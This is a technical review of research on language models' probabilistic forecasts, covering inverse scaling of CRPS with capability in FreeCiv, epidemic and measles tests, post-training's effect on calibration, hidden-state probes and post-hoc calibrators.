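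Merrill and colleagues measured capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which the research group Epoch AI compiles from the results of many public benchmarks. The index estimates benchmark difficulty and model ability together, so it can compare models tested on different benchmarks. The 28 models in the main comparison ranged from 114 (GPT-3.5 Turbo) to 155 (Claude Opus 4.6). The researchers calculated the rank correlation between capability and forecast quality. This correlation is +1 if the two orderings of the models match exactly, −1 if one is the reverse of the other, and close to 0 if they are unrelated.

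### Opposite verdicts on the same forecasts

| Questions | Score | Rank correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| Yes/no | Brier | +0.45 |
| Six quantities at turn 270 | CRPS | −0.42 |
| Four quantities that often fall | Brier, calculated from the quantiles | +0.50 |
| Four quantities that often fall | CRPS | −0.51 |

The first two rows use different questions, so the wording might have caused the difference. To check this, Merrill and colleagues derived yes/no forecasts from the quantiles. For each quantity and turn, they took the median outcome as a threshold. They then drew a curve through the model's five quantiles, read off the probability of passing the threshold, and computed its Brier score. The last two rows therefore show the same answers scored in two ways, and the correlation still changes sign.

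The reversal appears only at long horizons. For turns soon after the report, more capable models did better on the CRPS too. At turn 270, the correlation of −0.42 has a 95% interval of −0.72 to −0.02, which barely excludes zero. But the correlation stayed negative when the researchers left out any one developer, and it was −0.80 among ten models from OpenAI. They also sorted the panel into 16 families of related releases and drew one model at random from each. The correlation was negative in all 10,000 such draws.

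Capability is still a poor guide to the quality of any particular model's distributions. OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro both have a capability index of 147. But Lee and colleagues report results for nine models across all horizons, and o3 had the best normalised CRPS (0.283) while Gemini 2.5 Pro had the worst (0.590).

The result also depends heavily on one of the six quantities, the treasury.

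| Quantity at turn 270 | Rank correlation, CRPS |
|---|---|
| Treasury | −0.46 |
| Territory | −0.36 |
| Population | −0.12 |
| Cities | −0.10 |
| Overall score | +0.12 |
| Technologies | +0.22 |

In 91% of cases, the treasury ended more than 40% below its peak. Territory, population and the number of cities each declined in 35–48% of cases, while a civilization can't lose technologies under the rules. As Merrill and colleagues expected, the correlation is negative for the four quantities that often fall and positive for the other two. In the main text, they put the probability of getting all six signs right by chance at 1/64, treating each as an independent coin toss. They withdraw that figure in the appendix because a model's errors on different quantities in the same game are related, which makes a matching pattern more likely. Only the treasury result is statistically significant on its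 own. Without the treasury, the overall correlation at turn 270 shrinks to −0.26, which could easily be due to chance.

### How a higher upper quantile can help one score and hurt the other

When a quantity is growing, more capable models tend to extrapolate the growth further and raise their upper quantiles. As an invented example, suppose a growing quantity ends at 500 in 60% of cases and at 3,000 in the other 40%. A cautious forecaster gives a 10% chance of passing 1,000, so its 90% quantile is 1,000. A bolder one gives a 30% chance of passing 1,000 and sets its 90% quantile at 20,000.

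| | Cautious | Bold |
|---|---|---|
| Expected Brier score at 1,000 | 0.33 | 0.25 |
| Outcomes below the 90% quantile | 60% | 100% |
| Expected pinball loss at the 90% quantile | 750 | 1,850 |

The bold forecaster is better on the yes/no question, and its coverage at the 90% quantile is closer to 90%. But its pinball loss is much larger because its quantile is so far above any real outcome. It could have put the quantile at 4,000 without changing its answer at 1,000, and its loss would have been only 250.

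The measurements fit this account. For the four quantities that often fall, only 61% of outcomes at turn 270 were below the models' 90% quantiles on average. This share rose with capability (a rank correlation of +0.53), so more capable models' upper quantiles were better calibrated in this sense. Merrill and colleagues also found that the CRPS penalty was concentrated at the 90% quantile.

The distributions got wider as capability rose, with a rank correlation of +0.73 between capability and the distance from the 10% to the 90% quantile. Theory predicts that correctness and point-error rewards would instead make distributions collapse towards a single answer. A developer who widened a model's distributions in response to the FreeCiv result could make the problem worse.

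Merrill and colleagues describe the change as a rising upper tail above a fixed lower one. The 10% quantile does seem to have stayed fixed, since the share of outcomes below it didn't vary with capability. But the distance from the 10% quantile to the median grew with capability almost as consistently as the distance from the median to the 90% quantile, with correlations of +0.70 and +0.75. The more capable models must therefore have tended to forecast more growth at the median too.

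### Simulated epidemics and a linear control

A game has many moving parts, so Merrill and colleagues tested the explanation on simpler series. They simulated 50 epidemics with a standard model that divides a population of $N$ people into the susceptible $S$, the infected $I$ and the recovered. The number of new infections each day is

$$\beta\,\frac{S I}{N},$$

where $\beta$ is the transmission rate. Growth is nearly exponential at first and slows as the number of susceptible people falls. The researchers also cut transmission by 30–70% at a random date, as a lockdown might. The language models saw 60 days of rising counts with no label and forecast up to 210 days ahead.

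Extending the trend leads to a very large error here. A count that doubled every week would grow about a billionfold in 210 days, but none of the simulated populations exceeded one million. The rank correlation between capability and CRPS quality was −0.62, compared with +0.61 in a control where the series grew in a straight line, fell suddenly and then resumed its growth. (Both figures include Qwen2.5-7B, a small model added as a check. Without it they are −0.57 and +0.59.) When the fall was permanent, the correlation was +0.70. One appendix describes the control's correlation as null at every horizon, which doesn't match these figures, but neither a null nor a positive correlation would show inverse scaling on straight-line growth.

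A sudden fall alone therefore does not produce the effect. The researchers did not test series in which accelerating growth continues, and they argue that doing so would add little. But it would help show whether more capable models fail to expect a break, in which case they would do well on those series, or extend fast growth badly, in which case they would do poorly.

### Real series

The team then used historical data, again mostly without telling the models what the numbers measured. The correlation was −0.49 on 60 national series of COVID-19 cases. The team also reports inverse scaling for house prices in 19 American metropolitan areas and for 12 episodes of hyperinflation, but treats both results as indicating only direction because there are so few series. The influenza data gave a null result.

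The largest test covers 1,339 measles seasons in American states between 1928 and 1962, before the vaccine. Each model saw twelve weeks of counts. The correlation between capability and CRPS quality was −0.40 for forecasts 16 weeks ahead and −0.41 at 20 weeks. As in the game, the Brier score gave the opposite result. Merrill and colleagues tried nine thresholds for the 16-week forecasts, from the 10th to the 90th percentile of outcomes, and the correlation was positive at all nine, between +0.28 and +0.55.

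Since the CRPS adds up the Brier score over every threshold, the more capable models must do worse mostly at thresholds above the highest of the nine, in a range that fewer than one season in ten reached. Merrill and colleagues recommend the CRPS, the log score or Brier scores at several high thresholds. Judging by their measles results, the last option would work only if the thresholds went well beyond the range of ordinary outcomes.

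Telling the models what the series described removed the inverse scaling for COVID-19 and weakened it for house prices, simulated epidemics and measles, but made no difference for hyperinflation. Lack of knowledge doesn't explain the hyperinflation result, because four models identified the crisis in 46 of 48 answers when the researchers asked what was happening in each country at the time. While forecasting prices in Brazil in the late 1980s, Claude Opus 4.6 wrote that hyperinflation "could also stabilize (currency reform)", but it still followed the trend and gave medians about seven million times too high.

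### Problems with the comparison

The evidence is mostly observational. Models that score high on the index are newer and differ from older ones in data, size and post-training, so the correlation can't show which of these matters. A separate comparison of Llama 3.1 models did vary size and post-training, but it sampled continuations of a series and did not ask for quantiles. Among the eleven models that reasoned by default in the FreeCiv test, the correlation at turn 270 was −0.56, stronger than in the whole panel. This doesn't fit the explanation that the strongest models did worse because their reasoning was switched off.

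The choice of series is a more serious problem. Merrill and colleagues chose COVID-19, housing and hyperinflation because their trends had already broken. A forecaster who takes continued growth seriously will look bad on a set of booms that all ended. In a fair sample, some booms would continue, and a high upper quantile would help. We therefore can't tell from these results how often a user would meet this fault, as the researchers acknowledge.

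They offer the measles data as an answer, since their only severity requirement for a season was a peak of more than 50 cases. But in a November follow-up, also called *ForecastBench-Sim*, Lee, Merrill and colleagues (2026) describe the same 1,339 series as a selected, retrospective task. The researchers used the complete season to choose starting dates before the peak, whereas a health planner in the middle of an outbreak doesn't know whether the peak has passed.

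The measles forecasts were also usually too low. At 16 weeks, 79% of outcomes were above the models' 90% quantiles. A moderately higher 90% quantile would have improved the score in most seasons, so the worse CRPS of the more capable models must come largely from a minority of forecasts that were far too high. Merrill and colleagues instead attribute the penalty to outcomes more commonly staying near the median, where a high upper quantile worsens the score. That can't be right for measles, because 90% of outcomes were above the stated median.

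Lee and colleagues confirm that the forecasts are usually too low. Outcomes should exceed a 75% quantile at most a quarter of the time. In the measles series, averaged over 28 models, they exceeded it 60% of the time two weeks ahead and 82% of the time at 20 weeks. On a smaller matched set, naming the disease raised the 20-week figure from 86% to 92%. Naming the disease therefore weakened the inverse scaling but moved this quantile further from calibration. Both could happen if the name prevented some absurdly high forecasts while making the ordinary ones even lower.

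The correlations across models all use each model's mean score. Ranking the models limits the influence of any one model, but a few very bad forecasts can still decide a model's rank. A CRPS of 134 million on one measles season would add about 100,000 to an average over 1,339 seasons. Five models averaged more than 100,000 cases at 20 weeks. The problem wasn't limited to the strongest models, since those with very large averages included DeepSeek-V3, whose index of 137 is in the lower half of the panel. Three Mistral models averaged around 400 at 16 weeks, and without them the 16-week correlation falls to −0.20.

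A planner might agree that a forecast wrong by 100 million should count heavily because it is useless, though she could also spot the error at once because it exceeds her state's population. The median CRPS for each model, or the CRPS on the logarithm of the counts, would show whether the stronger models are also worse in seasons without absurd forecasts. The FreeCiv result is less open to this objection, because treasuries and territories in the game don't grow a billionfold.

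This result rests on only eleven games, each continued once. The interval of −0.72 to −0.02 comes from resampling the models while keeping the questions fixed, so it doesn't include the variation that would come from running different games. For example, a war that empties several treasuries late in one game affects every model's score on many related questions.

### The follow-up with newer models

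The newest models in the May panel were from early 2026. No independent repeat seems to have appeared, but the same group's November study is a partial substitute. Lee and colleagues tested 24 models with indices from 131 to 162, of which Anthropic's Claude Fable had the highest. They rebuilt the FreeCiv benchmark with eight games and continued each one 1,000 times from turn 60, so that a forecast could be compared with the whole distribution of outcomes instead of a single outcome. They report the excess CRPS, which is the forecast's score minus the score that the true distribution's quantiles would get.

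They also used two other simulators. Micropolis is an open-source version of the city-building game *SimCity*, and Starsim models the spread of a disease through 5,000 people.

| Simulation | Rank correlation of capability with CRPS quality | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| FreeCiv | +0.59 | 0.22 to 0.82 |
| Micropolis | +0.82 | 0.56 to 0.92 |
| Starsim | +0.75 | 0.49 to 0.88 |

The inverse scaling did not reappear. In FreeCiv, the correlation was positive at every horizon. Improvements in newer models don't seem to be the main reason. Nine of the 24 models had also been in the May panel, and the rank correlation among those nine in November was about +0.53. Nine models are too few for a precise estimate, but they show no sign of inverse scaling on the new questions.

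The shorter horizon isn't a full explanation either. The November questions stopped at turn 210 and the May questions at turn 270, but the May correlation was already −0.36 at turn 210.

The questions differ more. The new numerical set has no questions about the treasury, which had produced the strongest inverse scaling in May. It includes many counts of events, such as cities captured or wonders completed, and most of its quantities grow strongly after turn 60. Outcomes exceeded the models' 75% quantiles between 56% and 69% of the time, depending on the horizon. In the original benchmark, about half of treasury outcomes fell below the models' 10% quantiles at the longest horizons. If more capable models still expect more growth, that would help them on the new questions and hurt them on the treasury. This explanation fits both studies, but it is a guess, because Lee and colleagues don't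 report how the quantiles changed with capability.

A similar difference might explain the epidemic results. In May, the models forecast unlabelled numbers up to 210 days ahead. In Starsim, the forecasts are for 20 and 40 days ahead, and the prompt includes the transmission rate and the fact that the disease spreads through 5,000 people who become immune after infection. From this, a model can infer that the epidemic must end and that its upper quantile can't exceed the number of people not yet infected. This limits the extreme overestimates that hurt the models' results in May. Starsim also has only eight questions without an intervention.

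Even when stronger models gave better distributions, those distributions could still be poor. In FreeCiv, the models' 90% ranges contained between 22% and 77% of outcomes. Lee and colleagues compared the models with a simple baseline that adds the changes seen in the other games to the current value. Its normalised excess CRPS was 0.070, and the best model's was 0.402. The comparison is somewhat unfair, because the models hadn't seen how other games developed after turn 60. In Starsim, though, the report contained everything needed for a simple calculation with the standard epidemic equations. Only 7 of the 24 models beat that calculation, even though it gives a single number with no spread.

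### Choosing a model by its yes/no score

The November scores also allow a rough estimate of how much a user would lose by choosing a model from a yes/no leaderboard. For the best model on each set of yes/no questions, the table shows the excess CRPS on the numerical questions from the same simulation. Middling questions have a true probability between 5% and 95%, and rare ones 5% or less.

| Yes/no questions | Best model on them | Its excess CRPS | Lowest excess CRPS |
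|---|---|---|---|
| Micropolis, middling | GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.0286 | 0.0268 |
| Micropolis, rare | GPT-5.5 | 0.0284 | 0.0268 |
| FreeCiv, middling | Gemini 3 Flash | 0.422 | 0.402 |
| FreeCiv, rare | Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.725 | 0.402 |

In three of the four cases, the loss was 5–7%. The rankings by middling questions and by CRPS also mostly agreed, with a rank correlation of 0.82 in Micropolis and 0.66 in FreeCiv. For quantities like these, a yes/no leaderboard would be a reasonable way to choose a model.

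The exception is the set of rare events in FreeCiv, where the chosen model's excess CRPS is 80% higher than that of the best available model. The models could barely tell likely events from unlikely ones in that game, so those that gave every event a low probability did best on rare events. Outcomes already tended to exceed the models' quantiles, and such a model would presumably set its quantiles too low as well. Adding rare events to a leaderboard is therefore not a reliable substitute for scoring distributions, even though rare events seem closer to what someone using the tails of a distribution cares about.

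Neither study tests whether training on yes/no questions causes the worse distributions. Merrill and colleagues warn that if training continues to reward accuracy at thresholds, the fault is unlikely to be corrected and may get worse. The theory supports the claim that it is unlikely to be corrected, because a Brier reward doesn't constrain a forecast at thresholds that nobody asks about. The claim that it may get worse would need evidence that such training raises the upper quantiles, and they trained no models to test this. The index mostly reflects general ability, so a high score doesn't show that developers trained a model on yes/no forecasts.

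The simulators would make a direct test fairly easy to run. Lee and colleagues suggest using them for reinforcement learning, since new games can supply any number of questions and the replays immediately give the true distribution of outcomes. A developer could use them to compare yes/no training with CRPS training, and could include the treasury questions that the November benchmark left out.

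## Comparisons before and after post-training, and what can be recovered

Researchers can separate the effects of post-training from those of size and data by comparing the same model before and after post-training. Some developers release both versions, the first as a base model and the second as an instruct or chat model. Scoring both shows how post-training as a whole changed the model's distributions, but not which part of it caused the change.

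### Llama 3.1 at two sizes

Merrill and colleagues made this comparison with Meta's open Llama 3.1 models. They tested the 70-billion- and 405-billion-parameter versions, each before and after post-training, on the same 100 simulated epidemics and 100 linearly growing series. Base models don't reliably follow instructions, so the researchers couldn't ask them for quantiles. Instead they used a method introduced in *Large Language Models Are Zero-Shot Time Series Forecasters* (Gruver, Finzi et al., 2023). The prompt contains only the past numbers, and the model continues the list several times (here ten) to produce a sampled distribution.

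The table gives the CRPS for forecasts 210 days ahead. The trimmed averages leave out the most extreme series at both ends.

| Model | Epidemics, median | Epidemics, trimmed average | Straight lines, trimmed average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70B base | 190 | 3,100 | 6.04 |
| 70B instruct | 230 | 1.1 million | 7.25 |
| 405B base | 680 | 67,000 | 5.77 |
| 405B instruct | 23,000 | 3.6 × 10¹⁶ | 5.77 |

On the epidemics, larger model size and post-training each made the forecasts worse, and together they worsened them more than expected from their separate effects. At 70B, post-training barely changed the median but multiplied the CRPS by at least ten on 41% of the epidemics. At 405B, it raised the median 34-fold and multiplied the CRPS by at least ten on 63% of the epidemics. The share of forecasts that post-training worsened at least tenfold grew with the horizon, from zero at both sizes at 16 days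 to 27% at 70B and 51% at 405B at 90 days.

Post-training did no such damage to forecasts of the straight lines. The 70B model was 20% worse afterward, and the 405B model was unchanged. But these series had neither accelerating growth nor a crash, so we can't tell from this control which of the two exposes the problem.

Some of the errors are too large to come from extending the trend. Before trimming, the average CRPS of the 405B instruct model was 3.9 × 10⁵⁴. If daily infections rose from 0.1 to a million during the 60 days of history, about as steep a rise as these simulations allow, the same growth would reach roughly 10³⁰ 210 days later. The model's forecasts must have grown faster than anything in the data, or perhaps it ran digits together. Each number it writes becomes part of the input for the next, so a small overestimate can compound over 210 steps. A model that writes five quantiles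 directly doesn't have this problem, and Merrill and colleagues acknowledge that the result may not carry over to stated quantiles.

The experiment also isn't evidence about accuracy training in any of the three senses used here. "Instruct" covers instruction tuning, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF, which rewards answers that people prefer), safety training and training on answer format. None of these rewards a forecast for being right, and Meta has not released the versions in between. Merrill and colleagues also don't report whether the samples became narrower, which is what theory predicts for a correctness or point-error reward. The experiment does show that ordinary post-training can badly damage a sampled distribution, so a developer who starts from an instruct model may have this problem before any forecast training begins.

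### Earlier results on exams and time series

The best-known comparison of this kind is in OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023). OpenAI gave GPT-4 multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a collection of exam questions, and recorded the probability the model assigned to each of the letters A to D. These probabilities closely matched how often each option was right before post-training, but calibration was significantly worse afterwards. Because the test covers every option, not only the chosen one, it is more relevant to full distributions than most later work. OpenAI didn't say which stage of post-training caused the change, and *Semantic Calibration Prevails Where Token Confidence Fails* (2026) points out that OpenAI also didn't analyse how the probabilities had shifted.

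Gruver and colleagues found a similar pattern in numerical forecasts. They compared the base and chat versions of LLaMA-2 at each available size on eight real series, such as monthly airline passengers. The chat versions typically had a markedly worse CRPS. Larger models did better than smaller ones, unlike Llama 3.1 on the epidemic series, so size seems to hurt only on certain kinds of series. GPT-4 also did worse than the older GPT-3, and they suspected RLHF. That comparison is weaker because GPT-4 splits numbers into irregular groups of digits, which makes them harder to continue, whereas both versions of LLaMA-2 split numbers in the same way.

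Later studies also mostly find that base models are better calibrated than post-trained ones. *Semantic Calibration Prevails Where Token Confidence Fails* describes the evidence as consistent for language models, but there are exceptions among models that also read images. *Unveiling Uncertainty* (2024) compared several of these before and after fine-tuning and found that calibration improved more often than it got worse. Accuracy and average confidence both rose, and rising accuracy can make high confidence more justified, as in the trivia experiments of Damani and colleagues.

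Part of the damage may come from the chat format. According to *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026), instruction-tuned models are significantly more confident in an answer presented as their own than in the same answer supplied by the user. *Mapping from Meaning* (2025) compared Llama 2 with its chat version and found that the chat model's answers depended more on how the question was phrased. A user who samples one wording a hundred times may therefore miss some of the variation in a chat model's answers.

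### Why base models are calibrated, and why reasoning interferes

Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, offer an explanation for the difference. They sampled many answers to each question from a model and used another language model to group those with the same meaning, so that "Paris" and "It's Paris" counted as one answer. They took the share of samples in the largest group as the first model's confidence.

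Suppose that, on a certain class of questions, a model gives its most common answer in 70% of samples, but that answer is right only 60% of the time. Lowering the probability of every phrasing of that answer would reduce the training loss. Pretraining should find such an easy improvement, provided the model can predict, before it starts writing, how likely it is to give each answer. Nakkiran and colleagues prove that a model is well calibrated if and only if no improvement of this kind remains. They assume that pretraining finds these improvements, and have only partial proofs that it does.

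The explanation implies that calibration should fail after post-training, which replaces the loss that produced it, and when a model reasons at length before answering, because it can't easily predict at the start which answer it will reach. Nakkiran and colleagues tested models of 0.5 to 70 billion parameters on four sets of questions, with answers of one word, a full sentence or a chain of reasoning. Base models were reliably calibrated when they answered directly but not when they reasoned first, and instruct models were not reliably calibrated in any style.

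The result for reasoning makes most before-and-after comparisons of recent models harder to interpret. If a base model answers immediately and its trained successor reasons first, some of the difference in calibration may come from the reasoning rather than the reward. In a fair comparison, both models would reason first or both would answer immediately. These measurements also cover only the most likely answer, so they don't show how well either kind of model divides the remaining probability among the other answers.

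### What hidden states contain

A model that reports a poor distribution might still contain the information needed for a better one. Researchers look for that information with probes, small predictors they train on the model's hidden states (the numbers it computes internally as it processes text) while leaving the model unchanged.

Sarfati and colleagues trained probes to predict whether a forecaster's answer would be right. They used Eternis-Forecaster 8B, the overconfident model described earlier, and two general-purpose models from the Chinese developer Zhipu AI. The questions came from daily news and had short answers.

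| Model | Calibration error, stated | Calibration error, probe | AUROC, stated | AUROC, probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eternis-Forecaster 8B | 0.093 | 0.044 | 0.76 | 0.76 |
| GLM-4.7-Flash | 0.287 | 0.054 | 0.67 | 0.77 |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 0.255 | 0.102 | 0.69 | 0.78 |

For Eternis-Forecaster, the probe separated right from wrong answers no better than the stated confidences did. The problem was mostly that the stated confidences were too high. Answers given with 93% confidence were right 70% of the time, and those given with 75% confidence were right 44% of the time. Adjusting the confidences to match the accuracy of past forecasts might have fixed much of this without access to the hidden states. The GLM probes did seem to find information that the stated confidences lacked, although for GLM-4.7-Flash the advantage was no longer statistically clear after Sarfati and colleagues removed responses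 whose reasoning revealed the answer.

Comparing a probe with raw confidences favors the probe, because only the probe was trained on outcomes. Sarfati and colleagues made a fairer comparison in mathematics by also recalibrating the models' stated confidences. They reproduced Ma and colleagues' DCPO training on Qwen3-8B and tested the resulting model on 145 competition problems, with four attempts at each. The probe was better at telling right answers from wrong ones (an AUROC of 0.929 against 0.865), but the recalibrated confidences had lower calibration error (0.125 against 0.143). For Qwen3-8B without that training, the probe was clearly better on both measures.

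Another of their experiments bears more directly on whether the alternatives remain. They made the larger Eternis-Forecaster 32B answer without reasoning, then read off the probabilities of its possible answers, which included plausible candidates too rare to appear in 50 samples. When the model was allowed to reason, the probability of the leading candidate rose on 67% of the questions, but accuracy rose by only 1.9 percentage points. Much of the narrowing therefore happened during reasoning, and a user with access to the model's probabilities could recover a wider spread by reading them before the model reasons.

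A wider spread isn't necessarily a good one, because when the immediate answer was wrong, the right answer was usually missing from the candidates. Sarfati and colleagues didn't score the candidate probabilities as a distribution or compare them with the model's probabilities before forecast training.

### Probes for numerical quantiles

*Eliciting Numerical Predictive Distributions of LLMs Without Autoregression* applies probes to numerical predictions. The researchers gave Llama-2-7B a series of numbers and sampled the next number 100 times. They trained a probe to predict seven quantiles of those samples from the model's hidden states at the end of the series, before the model had written anything. The training used the pinball loss, with the model's samples in place of real outcomes.

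On artificial series, the probe's 90% ranges contained about 91% of the model's samples. On real series, they contained 88.5% when the probe's training data included other series from the same datasets, 82.1% when the datasets were entirely new, and 67.7% when the probe was trained only on artificial series.

These figures measure agreement with the model rather than with actual outcomes. If post-training had made the model's samples too narrow, a perfect probe would reproduce the same narrow ranges. The researchers compared their probes with actual outcomes only for single-number forecasts. The mean squared error was 0.056 for both the probe and the average of the model's samples, 0.072 for a standard statistical method, and 0.123 for repeating the last value. They report no similar baseline for the quantiles.

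The same kind of probe could test whether a better distribution remains inside a post-trained model. Researchers could train one probe on the base model and another on the instruct model, using real outcomes instead of samples as targets, and compare the probes' CRPS on new series. If the probes scored equally well but the models' own samples did not, post-training would have changed the model's reported distributions more than the information it encodes. Existing probes haven't established whether this is true for numerical distributions.

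### Correcting probabilities after training

Many users can't access a model's hidden states, but they can still correct its forecasts. The simplest methods use past forecasts and outcomes to learn how to adjust new forecasts. Platt scaling fits an S-shaped curve with two parameters. Isotonic regression fits a series of steps that never go down as the stated probability rises. Neither method can reverse the order of two forecasts, so they can improve calibration but can't add information about which events are more likely.

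Dai, Teehan and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning LLMs with Human Uncertainty*, developed a more flexible corrector, the Beta-Bernoulli Calibrator. A small language model with one billion parameters takes the question and another model's forecast as input and produces a curve over probabilities from 0% to 100%, built from five beta distributions. The mean of the curve is the corrected forecast. Training rewards the log score of that mean and also pulls the curve towards a histogram of human forecasts, which uses individual forecasts for Metaculus questions and prices over time for Polymarket questions.

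Dai and colleagues collected 11,355 yes/no questions from the two sites. They trained the calibrator on 7,824 and tested it on 1,614 that were settled later. They also tested it on 3,208 questions it hadn't seen in training, from another prediction market, Kalshi. The table gives Brier scores, with the last column showing models that other teams had trained on forecasting questions, starting from the same Qwen3 models. These are the *Future-as-Label* model for Qwen3-32B and the model of Chandak and colleagues for Qwen3-8B.

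| Starting model and test | Stated | Isotonic | Beta-Bernoulli | Trained forecaster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4, main test | 0.146 | 0.129 | 0.125 | – |
| Qwen3-32B, main test | 0.158 | 0.137 | 0.133 | 0.137 |
| Qwen3-8B, main test | 0.185 | 0.141 | 0.137 | 0.157 |
| Qwen3-32B, Kalshi | 0.238 | 0.244 | 0.228 | 0.258 |
| Qwen3-8B, Kalshi | 0.258 | 0.258 | 0.235 | 0.244 |

On the main test, isotonic regression alone gave about four fifths of the improvement for Claude Sonnet 4. Much of what these methods learn is probably how often events happen on the two sites. A version of the calibrator given only the question, without another model's forecast, scored 0.140, better than Claude's own forecasts. On Kalshi, isotonic regression did not help, and the *Future-as-Label* model did worse than the untrained Qwen3-32B. The Beta-Bernoulli Calibrator still improved the scores there, perhaps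 because it takes the question as input and can correct forecasts differently for different kinds of events.

### Training and external calibration at equal cost

Dai and colleagues argue that a calibrator can be a more efficient alternative to training with a proper score, but they didn't compare the two using equal amounts of computation. Their calibrator runs on a single graphics processor, and they trained it with several settings and random seeds before choosing the best versions. They don't report the total computation used for either the calibrator or the trained forecasters. Poor reporting of costs is common in this area. Xu and colleagues cite an audit in which none of eight papers on AI agents reported the cost of running them.

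The training data weren't matched either. The calibrator learned from the same two sites as the main test, while both trained forecasters learned mostly from questions generated from news. An equal comparison would need the same starting model, questions and computing budget, and no such comparison seems to exist.

Dai and colleagues also applied their calibrator to the trained forecasters, which gives a rough idea of what training adds. Calibration lowered the Brier score to 0.132 for the 32B model and 0.136 for the 8B model. Without forecast training, the calibrated scores were 0.133 and 0.137. These differences of 0.001 are smaller than the variation between runs of the calibrator. The trained models did rank events slightly better after calibration, with an AUROC 0.008 higher for the 32B model and 0.017 higher for the 8B model. On these yes/no questions, an external calibrator could provide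 most of the improvement in Brier score that came from training.

### From a corrected probability to a corrected tail

The Beta-Bernoulli Calibrator produces a curve that describes uncertainty about a probability, though it is easy to mistake for a predictive distribution. A curve concentrated around 60% and one spread widely around the same mean both forecast a 60% chance of yes. Neither shows how many measles cases to expect if the count passes a threshold.

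Correcting the probability at one threshold doesn't determine the rest of the distribution. Suppose a calibrator is fitted to forecasts in which events given a 25% chance happened 20% of the time. It would lower the chance of 2,400 or more new measles cases to 20% for both the calm forecaster, whose 90% quantile was 3,400, and the alarmed colleague, whose 90% quantile was 9,000. The correction wouldn't identify which of the two tails was wrong.

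A user could instead take the stated chance of passing every possible threshold and correct each one. Some corrections don't even produce a valid distribution when applied this way. The version of Platt scaling that Dai and colleagues use turns a stated probability $p$ into

$$\hat p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(Ap+B)}}.$$

With $A = 4$ and $B = -3$, for example, a stated 0% becomes 4.7%. The measles forecast would then give a 4.7% chance of more cases than there are people in the United States. A rising curve that keeps 0% at 0% and 100% at 100% avoids this, but its shape near 0% would depend on how the model had done on rare events that may be quite different from the one being forecast.

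Correcting the quantiles themselves is safer. A developer can divide each past outcome by the 90% quantile the model stated for it, find the ratio that 90% of cases stay below, and multiply future 90% quantiles by that ratio. This is a simple form of conformal prediction, a family of methods that adjust ranges to reach a chosen coverage on past data. If the ratio were 3, the calm forecaster's quantile would rise from 3,400 to 10,200 cases and the alarmed colleague's from 9,000 to 27,000. Coverage would be right on average if future questions resembled past ones, but the method lengthens every tail by the same factor, including those that were already long enough.

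A common factor also cannot restore differences between easy and hard cases once a model's samples have lost them, as happened after Park and colleagues trained on point error. Correcting extreme quantiles takes far more data. Only about two of 200 past outcomes should fall above a correct 99% quantile, too few to show whether the model's next 99% quantile is in the right place.

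## Benchmarks of ranges and quantiles on real quantities

Several benchmarks measure the size of the faults in models' distributions, whatever their cause, by asking models for ranges or quantiles of real quantities. The ranges are usually too narrow, but the size of the error depends heavily on the kind of question.

### Ranges for quantities in the news

*QuantSightBench* has 1,000 questions written from news articles using a method adapted from Chandak and colleagues. They were due to resolve between September 2025 and January 2026. One asks for the silver market's supply deficit in 2025, which was 117.6 million ounces. Models had to give a median, as well as lower and upper bounds with a 90% chance of containing the answer. In the main test, they could search about 320,000 articles from January to August 2025.

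None of the eleven models reached 90% coverage. The table shows eight of them.

| Model | Coverage of 90% ranges |
|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 79.1% |
| Grok 4 | 76.4% |
| GPT-5.4 | 75.3% |
| GPT-5.1 | 74.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 73.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 68.0% |
| GLM-4.7 | 62.7% |
| DeepSeek v3.2 | 61.5% |

Newer models generally did better than older ones from the same developer. Most models covered more than 80% of answers between 1 and 10, but less than 65% of answers above 100,000.

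These figures may overstate how well the models forecast, because some of the questions are about things that had already been decided or reported. A model could find the answers to two of the paper's three sample questions in the articles. One asks how much annual climate finance developed countries agreed to provide by 2035, which governments had settled in November 2024. The other asks for the death toll of the Air India crash of June 2025, which officials had put at 260 by July.

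Search helped the weaker open models most. GPT-5.1 and Sonnet 4.5 had slightly lower coverage with search than with only a short background note (74.6% against at least 76.0% for GPT-5.1, and 68.0% against at least 69.9% for Sonnet 4.5). More reasoning usually helped a little. With the background note, raising reasoning effort from low to high increased coverage from 65.4% to 72.6% for Opus 4.5, by about three points for Sonnet 4.5, and by two points for Gemini 3 Pro. GPT-5.1 did best at medium effort.

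Changing a few words in the prompt had about as large an effect. When the prompt asked for a range without specifying 90%, coverage fell from 75.3% to 68.2% for GPT-5.4 and from 73.6% to 67.0% for Opus 4.6. The models widened their ranges when asked for more confidence, but not by enough, and coverage fell further short of the requested level at 95% than at 80%.

### Reading coverage and width together

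The interval score combines coverage and width in one number. For a 90% range, it is the width plus 20 times the distance by which the outcome falls outside the range. The score equals 20 times the sum of the pinball losses at the 5% and 95% quantiles, so forecasters get the best expected score by reporting the quantiles they actually believe.

Suppose a forecaster can use the available evidence to predict next month's oil price with normally distributed errors and a standard deviation of \$5. A calibrated 90% range is then about \$16 wide. A second forecaster uses the same evidence but gives ranges only \$11.50 wide, which contain the price 75% of the time. A third ignores the evidence and always answers "\$26 to \$124". If prices vary around \$75 with a standard deviation of \$25, that range contains the price 95% of the time.

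| Forecaster | Width | Coverage | Average penalty for misses | Interval score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 16.4 | 90% | 4.2 | 20.6 |
| Too narrow | 11.5 | 75% | 12.4 | 23.9 |
| Uselessly wide | 98.0 | 95% | 9.4 | 107.4 |

The second forecaster's ranges are far more useful than the third's, even though the second misses the coverage target by 15 points and the third by only 5. A user could calibrate the second forecaster's ranges by multiplying their widths by 1.43, but rescaling the third's wouldn't supply the missing evidence.

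*Does Your Trial Simulator Know What the Drug Does?* (2026) compares language models with a statistical model fitted to a registry of past clinical trials. The largest language model's 90% ranges had an average width of 0.23 and covered 70% of results. The statistical model's ranges covered about 91%, but their average width was 0.60. If the language model's errors were normally distributed, widening its ranges to about 0.37 would bring them to 90% coverage, still much narrower than the statistical model's. The language model, though overconfident, may therefore be the better starting point for someone who can check it against past results.

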